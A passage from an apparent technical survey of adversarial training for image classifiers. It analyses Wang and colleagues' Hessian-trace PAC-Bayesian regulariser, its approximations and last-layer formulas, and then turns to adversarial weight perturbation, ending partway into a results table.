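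$$\min_\theta\left\{\hat R(\theta) + \frac{\sigma_0^2}{2}\mathrm{Tr}(H) + \frac{1}{2\beta\sigma_0^2}\|\theta\|_2^2\right\}.$$

The full bound adds the constants that do not depend on $Q$, and the theorem collects the neglected terms as $O(\sigma_0^4)$.

The first term is the adversarial training loss (AT or TRADES) at the mean weights. The trace term approximates, to second order, the increase in training loss from adding noise of variance $\sigma_0^2$ to every weight. The last term is ordinary weight decay, which shrinks as $\beta$ grows because a larger $\beta$ reduces the penalty on divergence from the prior. A wider prior penalises large weights less and curvature more.

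The weight-decay term alone can make the guarantee vacuous. In a network with a million weights, each about as large as $\sigma_0$, the term corresponds to a divergence of 500,000, which is 100 times the 5,000 at which the bound was still informative for CIFAR-10.

### How much the last step changes

The approximation $\ln(1+x)\approx x$ is good only for small $x$, here $\beta\sigma_0^2h_n$. Take a network with two weights, of curvature 0.1 and 10, and keep $\beta = 1{,}000$ and $\sigma_0^2 = 0.001$, so that $\beta\sigma_0^2 = 1$. The penalties are:

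| Curvature | Exact, $\frac{1}{2\beta}\ln(1+\beta\sigma_0^2h)$ | Linearised, $\frac{\sigma_0^2}{2}h$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.00005 | 0.00005 |
| 10 | 0.00120 | 0.00500 |
| Both | 0.00125 | 0.00505 |

The linearised penalty is four times too large, and nearly all of the excess comes from the high-curvature weight. The exact penalty grows slowly with that weight's curvature because $Q$ can be narrowed for that weight with only a modest increase in divergence. The linearised penalty does not allow for this narrowing. At curvature 10, a further unit of curvature increases the linearised penalty 11 times as much as the exact one.

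The two penalties can therefore rank solutions differently. A network with curvatures 0 and 12 has a trace penalty of 0.006 and an exact penalty of 0.00128. A network with curvatures 4 and 4 has a lower trace penalty, 0.004, but a higher exact penalty, 0.00161. Minimising the trace reduces total curvature, whereas the exact penalty can remain small despite high curvature if that curvature is concentrated in a few weights.

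The error of this step is labelled $O(\sigma_0^4)$, but it also depends on $\beta$, so it is not necessarily small. For small $\beta\sigma_0^2h_n$, the leading error is $\beta\sigma_0^4h_n^2/4$ per weight. If $\beta$ grows in proportion to the number of training examples, as Wang and colleagues say is common, and $\sigma_0^2$ stays fixed, the approximation gets worse as the dataset grows.

### A shorter route to the same objective

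Wang and colleagues do not give the following argument, but it needs only the two formulas above. Set every posterior variance equal to the prior variance, $\sigma_n^2=\sigma_0^2$, and do not optimise over variances at all. Every bracket in the divergence is then zero, so

$$\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)}{\beta} = \frac{\|\theta\|_2^2}{2\beta\sigma_0^2}, \qquad \mathbb{E}_Q\hat R\approx\hat R(\theta)+\frac{\sigma_0^2}{2}\mathrm{Tr}(H).$$

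Their sum is exactly the trace objective, with no logarithm to linearise.

The trace objective is the value of the bound at one permitted choice of $Q$, so under the quadratic approximation it is an upper bound on the minimum over diagonal Gaussians. It is close to that minimum only when $\beta\sigma_0^2h_n$ is small for the weights that matter. The theorem's equals sign between the minimum over $Q$ and the trace objective should therefore be read as "at most", apart from the fourth-order terms.

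The trace objective does not optimise the variance for each weight, but this matters little if the aim is a training objective. The PAC-Bayesian bound holds for every $Q$ at once, so one may search only among Gaussians with variance $\sigma_0^2$, and minimising the trace objective over $\theta$ does this.

The shortcut also makes clear that the guarantee is for networks with noise of variance $\sigma_0^2$ on every weight. If the test loss curves upwards around $\theta$, the network without noise should do better than the noisy networks do on average, but the theorem does not prove this.

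### Terms that the expansion leaves out

Both routes rely on the second-order expansion. Its first neglected term is

$$\frac18\sum_{i,j}\sigma_i^2\sigma_j^2\,\frac{\partial^4\hat R}{\partial\theta_i^2\,\partial\theta_j^2}.$$

Wang and colleagues set $\sigma_0^2 = 1/d$, where $d$ is the number of input features, because the weight matrices are initialised with this variance. They conclude that the error is of order $d^{-2}$, but that is the size of each summand's coefficient, and the sum runs over all pairs of weights. Their vision transformer ViT-L16 (an image classifier that processes a picture as a sequence of patches) has 1,024 features before its last layer. With ten classes, that layer has 10,240 weights and about 105 million ordered pairs. The number of pairs times $\sigma_0^4$ is 100, so the neglected term equals 12.5 times the average fourth derivative, while the trace term equals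 5 times the average curvature. The expansion is accurate for this layer only if the fourth derivatives are much smaller than the curvatures or largely cancel, and the choice of $\sigma_0$ does not ensure either.

We can check the approximation by adding noise to a trained network and measuring how much the loss rises. *Noise Stability Optimization* (Zhang et al.), a paper on fine-tuning, tested this for ordinary training. It averaged the increase in loss over 100 noise samples and compared it with $(\sigma^2/2)\mathrm{Tr}(H)$ for several noise levels and networks, finding an error below 3%. So the quadratic formula can work well for real networks when the noise is small. However, these measurements used the ordinary loss, and adversarial loss presents a difficulty of its own.

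Adversarial loss is a maximum over perturbations, and the maximising perturbation can change abruptly as the weights change. Where it does, the loss has a kink and no second derivative. In practice, researchers find a perturbation with PGD, hold it fixed and differentiate the loss on the perturbed image, as Wang and colleagues do in their formulas for the last layer. The resulting curvature does not account for the attacker choosing a new perturbation for each noisy network, so it tends to underestimate how much weight noise raises adversarial loss.

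### Negative curvature

Away from a minimum, some $h_n$ can be negative, meaning that the loss bends downwards. If $h_n$ is only slightly negative, the formula for the best variance gives a value above $\sigma_0^2$. With $\beta\sigma_0^2=1$ and $h_n=-0.5$, for example, the best variance is $2\sigma_0^2$. But Wang and colleagues assume that the best variance is at most $\sigma_0^2$ when they merge the remainder terms in their proof.

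When $h_n \le -1/(\beta\sigma_0^2)$, no best variance exists. The approximate bound falls towards minus infinity as the variance grows, even though the loss cannot be negative, because the quadratic formula no longer describes the loss at such large variances. *Leveraging Flatness to Improve Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for SGD* (2026) reports the same problem in a different kind of bound, for stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Optimising the noise variance in an existing bound of that kind gave a generalisation error of minus infinity, and the paper conjectures that the second-order approximation is the cause.

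Fixing all variances at $\sigma_0^2$ avoids this collapse, but positive and negative curvatures still cancel in the trace, so curvatures of 10 and $-10$ give the same zero penalty as a flat loss. A training method could lower the trace by making negative curvature more negative. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their Hessian has negative eigenvalues (curvatures along its principal directions), but report that the largest positive eigenvalue is much greater in magnitude than the most negative ones. In a small synthetic experiment, the spread of the eigenvalues fell along with the trace, which suggests that cancellation did not cause the reduction there.

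The bound in *Robust Fine-Tuning of Deep Neural Networks with Hessian-based Generalization Guarantees* (Ju, Li and Zhang, 2022) instead uses a truncated Hessian, with every negative eigenvalue set to zero, so negative curvature in one direction cannot offset positive curvature in another.

### What happens when the penalty weights are tuned

The algorithm of Wang and colleagues writes the two penalties as $\gamma\|\theta\|_2^2$ and $\lambda\,\mathrm{Tr}(H)$, with

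$$\gamma = \frac{1}{2\beta\sigma_0^2}, \qquad \lambda = \frac{\sigma_0^2}{2},$$

and applies the trace penalty to the last layer only. In theory, choosing $\beta$ and $\sigma_0^2$ fixes both weights. A change of prior variance at constant $\beta$ would move $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ in opposite directions, because their product is $1/(4\beta)$.

In the experiments, Wang and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0.001 for CIFAR and 0.0001 for ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. They then tried seven values of $\lambda$ between 0.00001 and 0.01 and kept the best. Any positive pair still corresponds to some prior variance and some $\beta$, namely $\sigma_0^2=2\lambda$ and $\beta = 1/(4\gamma\lambda)$. For four of their AT runs under $\ell_\infty$ attacks, these formulas give the following values:

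| Network and dataset | $\gamma$ | Chosen $\lambda$ | Implied $\sigma_0^2$ | Implied $\beta$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L16, CIFAR-10 | 0.001 | 0.00001 | 0.00002 | 25,000,000 |
| ViT-L16, CIFAR-100 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 25,000 |
| Hybrid-L16, CIFAR-10 | 0.001 | 0.0005 | 0.001 | 500,000 |
| ViT-L16, ImageNet | 0.0001 | 0.0005 | 0.001 | 5,000,000 |

An implied prior variance of 0.001 is close to the 1/1,024 that the theory suggests for these networks. The first two rows are hard to reconcile with any principle, because the implied $\sigma_0^2$ and $\beta$ each differ by a factor of 1,000 between them. Both rows use the same network and the same amount of data (50,000 real images plus a million synthetic ones in each case). The tuned objective is better understood as a regulariser that takes its form from the bound, with its strength chosen by experiment.

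The values of $\gamma$ also determine when the linearisation is accurate. Since $\beta\sigma_0^2 = 1/(2\gamma)$ is 500 for CIFAR and 5,000 for ImageNet, the curvature of a weight must be well below 0.002 or 0.0002 respectively. Zhang and colleagues measured a trace of 4,128 after ordinary fine-tuning of a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10, which is an average curvature of roughly 0.0002 over the network's 21 million or so weights. If every weight had exactly that curvature, the linearised penalty would be 5% too high at $\beta\sigma_0^2=500$ and 44% too high at 5,000. If 1% of the weights carried all the curvature, it would be too high by factors of about 4 and 22 respectively. These figures come from a different network and loss, but they suggest that the linearised objective can be far above the exact minimum in realistic settings.

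Wang and colleagues sometimes also changed $\lambda$ during training. One schedule set $\lambda$ to a hundredth of its final value for the first 10% of iterations, a tenth until halfway, and the full value after that. They reasoned that a strong curvature penalty at the start may lead to a region that is flat but has a high loss. The theorem allows such a schedule but does not require it, and a guarantee stated after training would still need values of $\beta$ and $\sigma_0^2$ from a list fixed in advance.

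### PACTran and the shared variance

*PACTran* (Ding, Chen and colleagues, 2022) contains the most similar derivation, but uses it to predict which of several pretrained networks would adapt best to a new classification task without fine-tuning each one. It starts from the same linear bound and scores each network by the smallest value the bound can take. To reduce computation, it holds the lower layers fixed and places $P$ and $Q$ on the last layer only.

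The Gibbs posterior attains that smallest value, which is $-(1/\beta)\ln Z$ plus constants, where $Z$ is the average of $e^{-\beta\hat L}$ over the prior and $\hat L$ is the ordinary training loss. Ding and colleagues note that this value has a closed form only for certain pairs of prior and loss. A Gaussian prior with cross-entropy is not one of them, so in that version they restricted $Q$ to a Gaussian with one variance shared by all weights.

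Wang and colleagues argue that two changes to PACTran may tighten the bound. They give each weight its own variance. They also choose the mean weights by minimising the loss, the weight penalty and the curvature penalty together, whereas PACTran leaves curvature out when it chooses the means.

The second change survives in the final objective, but the first does not. Their proof treats shared and separate variances as two cases and reaches the same trace penalty in both. (In the shared case, the printed proof has a stray factor of $1/\beta$ on the trace, which the final formula corrects.) Before linearisation, the best shared variance gives a curvature penalty of

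$$\frac{N}{2\beta}\ln\left(1+\frac{\beta\sigma_0^2}{N}\mathrm{Tr}(H)\right).$$

For the two weights with curvatures 0.1 and 10, this is 0.00180, which is more than the 0.00125 for separate variances but less than the 0.00505 after linearisation. This order always holds because the logarithm is concave. At the same mean weights, linearising therefore raises the value by more than separate variances lowered it.

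### Hessian-trace bounds for ordinary training

The derivation does not depend on an attacker, and the same trace term appears in work on ordinary training. Orvieto, Kersting and colleagues (2022), in *Anticorrelated Noise Injection for Improved Generalization*, combine the linear bound with the approximation $(s^2/2)\mathrm{Tr}(H)$ for the extra loss caused by Gaussian noise of variance $s^2$. They use this result to motivate a training method that adds noise to the weights at each step and subtracts it at the next. On average, the method follows the gradient of the loss plus a multiple of the trace, without computing the Hessian. *Flatness-Aware Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics* (2025) also minimises a trace-regularised loss, but takes the trace as a measure of flatness instead of deriving it from a bound.

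Setting the prior and posterior variances equal is common in this literature. *Towards Efficient LLMs Annealing with Principled Sample Selection* (2026), which concerns language models, uses the terms $(\sigma^2/2)\mathrm{Tr}(H)$ and $\|\vartheta\|^2/(2\sigma^2)$, where $\vartheta$ denotes the weights. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) keeps separate variances for $P$ and $Q$ and centres the prior on the initial weights, so its bound grows with the distance from initialisation rather than from zero.

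Zhang and colleagues prove a bound that differs more substantially. They centre the prior on pretrained weights, give $P$ and $Q$ the same variance $\sigma^2$, and expand both the training loss and the test loss. Expanding the test loss as well lets them bound the fixed network at the centre of $Q$, which Theorem 3 does not do. The curvature cost is proportional to $\sigma^2$ and the divergence cost to $1/\sigma^2$, so choosing the best $\sigma^2$ turns their sum into the square root of a product. In simplified form,

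$$\text{test loss} \;\lesssim\; \text{training loss} + \sqrt{\frac{C\alpha r^2}{m}},$$

where $C$ bounds the loss, $r$ is the largest permitted distance from the pretrained weights, and $\alpha$ is the largest Hessian trace for any permitted weights and any example.

The trace objective of Theorem 3 has a similar structure. If one could choose $\sigma_0^2$ freely, the sum of its two penalties would have a minimum of $\|\theta\|_2\sqrt{\mathrm{Tr}(H)/\beta}$ (for a positive trace), so curvature would matter more for a network with large weights.

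Zhang and colleagues say that their bound is non-vacuous and matches the scale of the gaps they observed. However, they suggest measuring $\alpha$ on the training and test data together, so the reported number depends partly on the test set and is not a guarantee available beforehand. The proof also requires a bounded loss and a Hessian that changes smoothly with the weights. Ju and colleagues impose similar conditions on every activation function, which excludes the common ReLU because its slope jumps at zero. Adversarial loss takes a maximum over perturbations, which can break the smoothness condition even when the activations are smooth, so these proofs do not apply to it without changes.

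## Computing the curvature penalty at the last layer

Minimising the objective of Theorem 3 requires computing the trace of the Hessian at every training step, which takes far too much computation for a large network. Wang and colleagues therefore penalise the trace for the last layer only, where they can compute it with a short formula. The claim that this penalty also flattens the loss in the other layers, which hold nearly all the weights, rests on a theorem and a small experiment.

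### Why the full trace is impractical

ViT-L16 has 24 layers with about 12.6 million weights each, or roughly 300 million in total. Its Hessian would have about $9\times10^{16}$ entries and take up 360 petabytes at four bytes per entry. The trace depends only on the diagonal, but computing it one weight at a time would take 300 million passes through the network.

Hutchinson's method estimates the trace of $H$ by drawing a random vector $v$, whose entries are $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and computing $v^\top Hv$. The product $v_iv_j$ averages to 0 when $i \neq j$ and equals 1 when $i=j$, so the average of $v^\top Hv$ is the trace. As *PyHessian* (2019) explains, this requires only the product $Hv$, which can be computed efficiently without building or storing $H$.

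The drawback is the variance of a single draw, which is $2\sum_{i\neq j}H_{ij}^2$. For example, a two-weight Hessian with diagonal entries of 5 and off-diagonal entries of 4 has a trace of 10, but each draw gives either 18 or 2, a standard deviation of 8. Averaging 100 draws reduces the standard deviation to 0.8, and *On the Lipschitz Constant of Deep Networks and Double Descent* (2023) uses 100 draws for each estimate. That is practical for an occasional measurement, but a training penalty needs a new estimate at every step, and the program must then differentiate that estimate with respect to the weights.

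Wang and colleagues judge Hutchinson's estimate too noisy for training in practice, but they give no figures. Others have trained with random estimates in work on ordinary generalisation. *A Deeper Look at the Hessian Eigenspectrum of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) proposes a penalty on the trace of each layer's Hessian and uses Hutchinson's method to compute traces. *Regularizing Deep Neural Networks with Stochastic Estimators of Hessian Trace* (2022) also penalises the trace, to limit the size of the Hessian's eigenvalues.

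Another way to penalise curvature is to add noise to the weights during training. In their work on noise stability, Zhang and colleagues found that noise in one direction barely helped, raising test accuracy on an aircraft-recognition task from 59.8% to 60.4%. They suspected that randomness in the implied curvature penalty was to blame, so they averaged the gradients at $\theta+\xi$ and $\theta-\xi$, which cancels the first-order effects of the noise and keeps the curvature term. Accuracy rose to 62.3%, with twice the computation of ordinary training. When both methods used the same amount of computation, paired noise still gave better accuracy than unpaired noise and a trace about 10.6% smaller.

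This method is also attractive in theory because the noise-averaged loss is the term $\mathbb{E}_Q\hat R$ in the PAC-Bayesian bound before any approximation. But Zhang and colleagues tested it without adversarial attacks. In adversarial training, each of the two noisy networks would need its own PGD attack.

### The formula for adversarial training

Let $x'$ be the perturbed image and $z'$ the list of features that the last layer receives from the layers below. The last layer multiplies these features by its weights $w_{jk}$ to produce a score for each class $k$, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities $s_k$. The first derivative of the cross-entropy with respect to one of these weights is

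$$\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{CE}}{\partial w_{jk}} = z'_j\,(s_k-y_k),$$

where $y_k$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Differentiating again removes $y_k$, which is a constant, and leaves

$$\frac{\partial^2\mathrm{CE}}{\partial w_{jk}^2} = z_j'^2\,(s_k-s_k^2).$$

Summing over all features and classes gives the trace for one image:

$$\mathrm{Tr}H_{\mathrm{AT}}(x') = \|z'\|_2^2\sum_k(s_k-s_k^2) = \|z'\|_2^2\Big(1-\sum_k s_k^2\Big).$$

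Wang and colleagues state in Proposition 1 that the last-layer trace of the AT loss is the average of this quantity over the training set. The formula applies to any network that ends in a linear layer and a softmax, regardless of its earlier layers.

Suppose the network gives three classes the probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the squared feature norm is 50. The values of $s_k-s_k^2$ are 0.21, 0.16 and 0.09, which sum to 0.46, so the trace is 23. With $\lambda=0.0005$ the penalty is 0.0115. If the first class is correct, the cross-entropy is $-\ln 0.7\approx0.357$, and the penalty adds about 3% to it.

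The factor $1-\sum_k s_k^2$ is the probability that two labels drawn independently from the network's predicted probabilities differ. It is zero when one class has probability 1. With ten classes, its maximum is 0.9, reached when all classes are equally likely.

*A Theoretical Explanation of Activation Sparsity through Flat Minima and Adversarial Robustness* (2023) relates the Hessian trace under cross-entropy to the expected squared norm of the gradient. At the last layer, the two are equal if the label is drawn from the network's own probabilities. In the example, the squared gradient norm is 7, 57 or 67 when the label is the first, second or third class, respectively. Weighting these values by their probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 gives 23 again.

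### How a network can lower the penalty

The penalty falls when the features shrink or the predictions become more confident. It doesn't contain the label, so confidence in a wrong answer lowers it as well. If the third class in the example were correct, the cross-entropy would be 2.30 and the penalty would still be 0.0115.

The cross-entropy then has the opposite effect on the first class's score, and a much larger one. Its derivative with respect to that score is 0.7, so gradient descent on the cross-entropy lowers the score. The derivative of the penalty is about $-0.006$, which favours raising it. The ratio depends on the feature norm, however, and a squared norm of 50 may be low for a vision transformer. These networks normalise their features before the last layer, and without the learned scale factors that follow, the squared norm for ViT-L16 would be about 1,024. The derivative of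 the penalty would then be about $-0.11$, still only a sixth the size of the cross-entropy's.

Shrinking the features can lower the penalty without making the network more robust. In a ReLU network, halving the weights that produce the features and doubling those of the last layer leaves every prediction the same, for clean and attacked images alike, but the squared feature norm in the example falls from 50 to 12.5 and the trace from 23 to 5.75. *An accurate flatness measure to estimate the generalization performance of CNN models* (2026) notes that this kind of rescaling can change the Hessian's eigenvalues arbitrarily. In *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima* (2021), the largest Hessian eigenvalue of an adversarially trained network was 1,990. Scaling the model up reduced this to 505 and scaling it down raised it to 7,936, with no effect on robustness.

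Weight decay only partly closes the loophole. The term $\gamma\|\theta\|_2^2$ penalises larger weights in the last layer, but it also rewards smaller weights in the layer below. *FAM* (2023) instead penalises the product of a layer's squared weight norm and its Hessian trace. Doubling the last-layer weights multiplies the first factor by four, and halving the features divides the second by four, so the product does not change. Wang and colleagues add the two quantities, so rescaling alone can reduce their objective.

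### The TRADES version

For TRADES, write $z$ and $s$ for the clean image's features and probabilities, and $z'$ and $s'$ for those of the perturbed image. Proposition 2 gives the last-layer trace for one pair of images as

$$\mathrm{Tr}H_{\mathrm{T}}(x,x') = \|z\|_2^2\Big(1-\sum_k s_k^2\Big) + \lambda_t\|z'\|_2^2\Big(1-\sum_k s_k'^2\Big).$$

The first term comes from the clean cross-entropy, as in Proposition 1. The second holds only if one stops the gradient at the clean logits (the class scores before the softmax) and so treats $s$ as a constant when differentiating the divergence. The divergence then behaves like a cross-entropy with $s$ as its label, and the AT derivation applies. Wang and colleagues report that training is more stable with the gradient stopped. If the gradient also passes through the clean logits, the trace acquires an extra term $G$ that depends on both sets of features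 and predictions.

Suppose the clean probabilities are 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, the perturbed ones are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and both squared feature norms are 50. With $\lambda_t=6$, the value Wang and colleagues used, the clean image contributes 9.25 to the trace and the perturbed image contributes $6\times23=138$. With $\lambda=0.0005$, the penalty is 0.074. If the first class is correct, the TRADES loss is 0.839.

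The extra term can be large enough to matter. Suppose an attack has no effect, so that the clean and perturbed features are identical. The divergence is then zero for every setting of the last-layer weights, so its true curvature is also zero. The formula with the stopped gradient still adds $\lambda_t$ times the clean trace. If the clean trace is 23, the formula gives a total of 161, seven times the true total of 23. TRADES training pushes the network towards this situation, in which perturbations barely change the prediction. Proposition 2 is therefore best regarded as the curvature of a modified loss in which the clean prediction is a fixed target. It can be far too high for the TRADES loss as originally defined.

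### The training loop and the choice of λ

Algorithm 1 of Wang and colleagues builds the training loss for each batch as follows:

1. Run PGD against the current network to perturb each image, maximising the cross-entropy for AT or the divergence for TRADES. The experiments used ten PGD steps on CIFAR and seven on ImageNet.
2. Pass the perturbed image through the network and record its last-layer features and class probabilities. For TRADES, do the same with the clean image.
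3. Compute the AT or TRADES loss and add $\lambda$ times the matching trace formula.
4. Average over the batch and add $\gamma\|\theta\|_2^2$.

An ordinary gradient step on the result then updates all the weights. The formula uses only numbers that the network has already computed to make its prediction, so the extra computation doesn't grow with depth. The penalty measures curvature at the last layer, but its gradient reaches every layer because every layer helps determine the features and probabilities. The attack in the first step is chosen to raise the loss alone, without the penalty. Wang and colleagues derive similar formulas for two other adversarial losses, adversarial logit pairing (ALP) and MART, which gives more weight to misclassified images.

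To test how much the choice of $\lambda$ matters, they trained ViT-L16 on ImageNet under $\ell_\infty$ attacks, varying only $\lambda$. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack was highest at $\lambda=0.0005$ for both AT and TRADES, and only slightly lower elsewhere between 0.0001 and 0.001, which makes $\lambda$ easier to tune.

For ViT-L16, the best value also agrees with the theoretical prior variance of 1/1,024, which corresponds to $\lambda\approx0.00049$. This could easily be a coincidence, because the smaller ViT-B16 shows no such agreement. With 768 features, its theoretical value is 0.00065, but its best settings on ImageNet were 6.5 to 13 times lower, at 0.0001 for AT under $\ell_\infty$ attacks and 0.00005 for the other three combinations of loss and attack.

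The schedule for $\lambda$ mattered on ImageNet, where increasing it during training worked better than holding it constant. On CIFAR it made little difference.

### From the last layer to the layers below

Theorem 3 requires the trace over all the weights. Adding noise only to the last layer doesn't avoid this, because the divergence would be infinite with no noise in the lower layers. Penalising only the last layer's curvature therefore leaves part of the bound uncontrolled, unless the penalty also limits curvature in the lower layers.

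Theorem 4 is the argument that it does. It concerns feed-forward networks with ReLU activations, which pass positive values on unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Let $a^{(i)}$ be the input to layer $i$, $W^{(i)}$ the weights of that layer and $g_k$ the final score for class $k$. For one image, the theorem gives the trace for the weights of layer $i-1$ as

$$\mathrm{Tr}H\big(W^{(i-1)}\big) = \|a^{(i-1)}\|_2^2\sum_{k}\sum_{d:\,a_d^{(i)}>0}\mathcal{H}^{(i)}_{k,d}, \qquad \mathcal{H}^{(i)}_{k,d} = \left(\frac{\partial g_k}{\partial a^{(i)}_d}\right)^2(s_k-s_k^2).$$

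Each $\mathcal{H}^{(i)}_{k,d}$ combines the effect of neuron $d$ on a class score with the same uncertainty factor $s_k-s_k^2$ that appears at the last layer. The chain rule then links successive layers:

$$\max_{k,d}\mathcal{H}^{(i)}_{k,d} \;\le\; \|W^{(i)}\|_1^2\,\max_{k,d}\mathcal{H}^{(i+1)}_{k,d}.$$

The norm $\|W^{(i)}\|_1$ is the largest sum of absolute weights leaving any single neuron. Wang and colleagues conclude that regularising the last layer implicitly regularises the layers below it.

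The usefulness of this inequality depends on the size of those norms. If three successive layers each have a norm of 3, the limit three layers down is $9^3=729$ times the limit at the top. Wang and colleagues cite earlier evidence that robust training itself restrains weight norms, but they don't report the norms of their own networks. The inequality also limits only the largest $\mathcal{H}$, whereas the trace sums one such value for every class and active neuron.

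Rescaling the weights can lower the last-layer trace while raising the curvature below it. Halving the weights that produce the features and doubling the last-layer weights divides the last-layer trace by four, but multiplies the curvature for the halved weights by four, because a change of a given size in one of them moves the class scores twice as far. The theorem still holds because the last layer's squared norm also grows fourfold. It therefore supports the conclusion of Wang and colleagues only if something else, such as weight decay, keeps the norms from growing.

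The trace formula is also wrong for the lower layers. A last-layer weight affects only one class score, but a weight lower down affects all of them. The exact second derivative therefore includes products of effects on different scores, which the proof omits. In the running example, a weight that raises all three scores by one unit changes no probability, so its curvature is zero, but the formula gives 0.46. The formula can also be too low. With two classes at probability 0.5, a weight that raises one score by one unit and lowers the other by the same amount has a true curvature of 1, but the formula gives 0.5. The exact value is never more than twice the formula's, so the argument for an upper limit still holds with an extra factor of two, but the theorem's claim of equality does not.

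Wang and colleagues also set the second derivative of ReLU to zero. This is exact except at the kink, where they rely on software returning zero.

The main experiments used vision transformers, to which Theorem 4 does not apply. Their attention layers multiply quantities that each depend on the weights, and their usual activation function is smooth. A class score can therefore curve as a single weight changes, which adds a curvature term that is absent from the theorem. The last-layer formula is still exact, but there is no proof that penalising last-layer curvature reduces curvature in the rest of a transformer. Wang and colleagues report no curvature measurements for the lower layers, though Hutchinson's method could estimate it after training.

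### The Two Moons experiment

Wang and colleagues measured the full trace for a network small enough to allow it. They trained the network on 500 points from the Two Moons dataset, in which points in a plane form two interlocking crescents, one for each class. The network has two hidden layers of 100 ReLU neurons each and an output layer for the two classes. Excluding biases, it has 10,400 weights, of which only 200 are in the last layer.

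They trained with AT for 100 epochs against a one-step PGD attack with an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 0.02. One run had no curvature penalty, one penalised the last-layer trace with weight 0.5, and one penalised the full trace with weight 0.05. During training they computed the full trace by differentiating twice.

The trace fell even without a penalty, but it fell further with either the last-layer penalty or the full penalty. After about the 60th epoch, the last-layer penalty was nearly as effective as the full one. Curvature in the first layer was small from the start, so the effect appeared mainly in the second and third layers.

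This is direct evidence that a penalty on 2% of the weights can flatten the loss for the others. It does not show that the two penalties are equally effective at the same strength, since the last-layer penalty's coefficient was ten times as large. Wang and colleagues explain that it needed to be stronger because it leaves out the other layers. The coefficient of 0.5 was 50 times the largest value they tried on CIFAR or ImageNet, although the values are not directly comparable because feature norms differ between networks. The network meets the conditions of Theorem 4 and has only two hidden layers over which the weight norms can compound. The experiment measured only curvature, not robust accuracy on new points.

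### A perturbation that moves with the weights

Both propositions hold $x'$ fixed, although the worst perturbation changes with the weights. A toy loss with one weight $\theta$ and a perturbation $\delta$ between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$ shows what this can hide:

$$\ell(\theta,\delta) = \theta\delta-\tfrac12\delta^2.$$

When $\theta$ lies between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$, the worst perturbation is $\delta=\theta$ and the adversarial loss is $\theta^2/2$, which has a curvature of 1. With $\delta$ held fixed, the loss is linear in $\theta$ and has zero curvature, so all the curvature comes from the attacker changing $\delta$ in response to $\theta$.

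Holding $x'$ fixed is less of an approximation than this suggests for PGD under an $\ell_\infty$ limit. Each step uses only the signs of the gradient, and a very small change in the weights almost never flips a sign, so PGD returns exactly the same perturbation from a given starting point. Proposition 1 therefore gives the correct curvature of the PGD loss at almost every setting of the weights, and backpropagating through the attack would not change the result. However, the bound concerns weight noise of standard deviation $\sigma_0$, which may flip many signs and cause large jumps in the perturbation that a second derivative at one point does not capture.

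Under an $\ell_2$ limit, which Wang and colleagues also used on ImageNet, PGD normally follows the direction of the gradient itself. The perturbation then changes continuously with the weights, which affects the penalty's gradient as well as its value. When its conditions hold, Danskin's theorem allows a training step to ignore this change for the adversarial loss, but not for the curvature penalty, because $x'$ does not maximise the penalty. An exact gradient would require backpropagating through every PGD step, which would take much more memory. Algorithm 1 omits the contribution from the changing perturbation.

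Researchers could measure the resulting error by repeating Zhang and colleagues' weight-noise check on the adversarial loss, first with the old perturbations and then with perturbations recomputed for each noisy copy of the network. Wang and colleagues do not report this test.

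## Penalties based on weight perturbation and weight correlation

Trace-of-Hessian regularisation uses derivatives to estimate how much weight noise would raise the adversarial loss. Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) actually changes the weights and trains on the loss that results. Wu, Xia and Wang (2020), in *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, proposed the objective

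$$\min_\theta\;\max_{v}\;\hat R(\theta+v),\qquad \|v_l\|\le\rho\,\|\theta_l\|\ \text{ for every layer } l.$$

Here $v$ is a change to the weights, and $v_l$ and $\theta_l$ are the parts of $v$ and $\theta$ in layer $l$. The adversarial loss $\hat R$ already contains a maximum over a separate perturbation of each image, and AWP adds a maximum over a single $v$ shared by all images. With $\rho = 0.005$, a layer whose weight vector has norm 20 can move by at most 0.1.

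AWP's limit is relative to the length of each layer's weight vector, so rescaling a ReLU network's layers without changing its outputs leaves AWP's objective the same. AWP therefore avoids the rescaling problem that affects the trace penalty.

### One training step

AWP's default version handles a batch as follows:

1. Run ten PGD steps against the network with weights $\theta$ to perturb each image.
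2. Compute the gradient of the batch's average loss with respect to the weights, and take one step uphill in each layer, up to the limit. This gives $v$.
3. Compute the gradient again on the same perturbed images, now at $\theta+v$.
4. Return to $\theta$ and apply that gradient there: $\theta \leftarrow \theta-\eta\,\nabla\hat R(\theta+v)$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate.

For TRADES, the TRADES loss replaces the AT loss. Wu and colleagues also tried five and ten gradient ascent steps for $v$, which made almost no difference. Repeating the first two steps of the procedure, so that PGD attacks the perturbed network, helped only slightly.

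Wang and colleagues compare AWP to sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which Foret, Kleiner and colleagues developed for ordinary training on clean images. Both methods move the weights a short way in a direction that increases the loss, compute the gradient there and apply it to the original weights. AWP is close to SAM applied to the adversarial loss, but it limits the relative change in each layer, whereas standard SAM limits the length of the change to the whole weight vector.

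AT with ten PGD steps needs eleven forward and backward passes per batch, ten for the attack and one for the update. AWP adds a twelfth, an increase of 9%, which is consistent with the overhead of about 8% that Wu and colleagues report. Two NeurIPS reviewers of *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020) doubted this figure, and one thought the computation could more than double. The overhead depends on the network and the software. On the vision transformer ViT-L16, Wang and colleagues measured 3.7 images per second per chip with AWP and 5.5 with plain AT, so each image took almost 50% longer. Peak memory rose by 36%.

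### AWP's original results

Wu and colleagues trained PreAct ResNet-18, a variant of ResNet-18, for 200 epochs with and without AWP. They measured test accuracy under 20-step PGD at the best and last checkpoints. SVHN is a dataset of photographed house numbers, and CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

| Data and attack | AT, best | AT+AWP, best | AT, last | AT+AWP, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
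| SVHN, $\ell_\infty$ | 53.36% | 59.12% | 44.49% | 55.87% |
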